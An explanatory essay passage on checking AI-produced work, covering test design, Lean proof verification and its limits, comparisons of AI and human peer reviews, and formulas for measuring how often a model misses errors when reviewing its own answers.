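An engineer would need about 4,300 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Fewer tests can be enough if they are well chosen, but choosing them requires some idea of what might go wrong.

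Whoever writes the tests can also repeat the author's mistake. Song's planted errors included a function that counted Saturdays as working days. Suppose a model made that mistake because it misunderstood the task, then wrote a test expecting six working days from Monday to Saturday. The function would pass because the expected answer came from the same misunderstanding. A developer can avoid this by having someone else write the expected answers from the original requirements before seeing the program.

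A proof checker verifies every line of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. It applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof, so the author and reviewers can't get an invalid step accepted by agreeing that it is valid.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a proof of this kind for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

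The work exposed errors that had survived in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom singled out 34 departures from the published record as significant. The most serious concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved it by another route. The mathematicians had reached the right conclusion, but generations of readers had missed some of the faults in the argument.

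A checker can confirm that a proof is valid without showing that it proves the intended claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but allows zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 makes it false. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any attempt to prove it. An accidentally easier statement is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof that readers mistake for a proof of the harder one.

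OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical results shows why readers need to look at the statement that Lean checked. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of those papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result.

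Even an expert may find the statement hard to check. The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The Xena post reports that its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked those 26 definitions carefully, and it presents the successful proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false and should have had no proof. The proof would not rule out an extra group on the list, because the list would still be complete.

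Someone also has to run the checker. When the post's author was asked by Anthropic to examine Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and they declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores. Checkers can also have bugs, and Lean has had one that affected the soundness of its proofs.

### What a human reviewer adds

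No test or proof checker can decide whether an article's argument is convincing or its topic important. King and Worthington compared people and models on such judgments, using 124 papers submitted to a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared Claude's reviews with 134 human ones. A review won only if GPT-5.5 rated it better in both reading orders.

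Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in every pair. When GPT-5.5 could also read the paper, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, according to Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026). The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

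GPT-5.5 comes from a different company than Claude, but models from different companies can share preferences, such as one for flattering answers, so the human judgments are important. Turner reports that three former journal editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, though these covered only ten pairs of reviews. The editors didn't know that a model had written any of the reviews. The AI reviews also kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in an AI style or compared reviews of similar length.

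Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays the criticisms that a model generated the criteria for comparing the reviews and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. Erz still considers models excellent reviewers. The criticisms make the size of the AI reviews' advantage uncertain, but they don't easily explain why the editors preferred those reviews so often.

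A better reviewer does not always add more to an existing review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60% were correct, significant and supported by enough evidence, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

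The three models were correct 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% for the best human reviewers. King and Worthington, however, found fewer incorrect claims in the AI reviews than in the human ones. They used a newer model, which may explain the difference, but the two teams also chose their human reviewers and checked the claims in different ways.

The models repeated each other's criticisms more often than people did. The researchers took two models' reviews of the same paper and paired each criticism in one with each criticism in the other. In 21% of the pairs, both criticisms made the same point, compared with about 3% for two people. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the models made fewer criticisms. If two reviews have four criticisms each and every criticism has one match, 4 of the 16 pairs agree, or 25%. If they have nine each, complete agreement means that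 only 9 of the 81 pairs agree, or 11%. Even so, the models came much closer to complete agreement than the people did.

Suppose a paper has 20 faults and one model finds 10 of them. A second model also finds 10, but 8 are the same, so it adds 2. A person finds only 6, but these include 3 that the first model missed, so the person is the better addition despite finding fewer faults overall.

A first AI reviewer can be just as useful an addition to a group of human reviewers. About 26% of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. But the three models together raised only 46% of the points that a human reviewer had made. Replacing one person with a model therefore loses little variety, but replacing everyone loses much more. Wei and colleagues measured such collective effects in their study of conference submissions, but King and Worthington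 did not.

To preserve this variety, the person should review the work before seeing the model's review. Otherwise the model's verdict could sway the person, as the shuffled computer rankings swayed fingerprint examiners.

### How to measure a self-reviewer

A developer can find out how well a model reviews its own work by doing the following:

1. Give the model new tasks like those it will do in use, and have it review its own fresh answers in the same conversational arrangement. Khullar and colleagues found that tests on other models' work can miss self-attribution bias.
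2. Have a test or an expert who hasn't seen the reviews decide which answers are wrong. Include answers the model approved, because the errors it missed are among them.
3. Calculate the miss rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the model approved, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers that it rejected. A reviewer that rejects everything misses nothing.
4. To separate an authorship effect from an inherited bias, have the same model review the answers again in a fresh context, then have a different model review them. If only the different model catches an error, it may simply be more capable.

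The number of errors needed for a reliable miss rate comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion. For a rate near *p* and a margin of *d* on either side, with 95% confidence, it is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a miss rate near 20% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 errors. To find that many errors, the developer needs labels for about 2,460 answers if the model errs on 10% of its tasks, or about 12,300 if it errs on 2%. With 30 errors, the number Li had for DeepSeek-Chat, the margin would be about 14 points.

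The formula assumes that the errors are independent. If they come in groups of five, each group from one project, and missing one error has a correlation of 0.2 with missing another from the same project, the developer needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many errors, or about 443. Kohli used the same correction to calculate how many independent votes a panel was worth.

Expert labels are expensive, so a developer may want another model to supply most of them. Kim, Yoon and colleagues faced this problem with 65,704 pairs of criticisms. They labeled 164 pairs by hand and found that GPT-5.4 recognized 87.1% of the pairs that made the same point and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. They then corrected its totals with a formula from epidemiology:

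True share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a labeling model with the same two rates flags 5% of the answers that a self-reviewer has approved. The formula gives an error rate of 0.018 / 0.839, or about 2.1%, among the approved answers. But the errors in these answers are the ones the self-reviewer missed, and a labeling model with similar blind spots will also miss more of them than usual. If it detects only 40% of them, the true error rate is 0.018 / 0.368, or 4.9%. The developer therefore needs experts to label a random sample of the approved answers, and has to measure the labeling model's detection rate on the errors they find.
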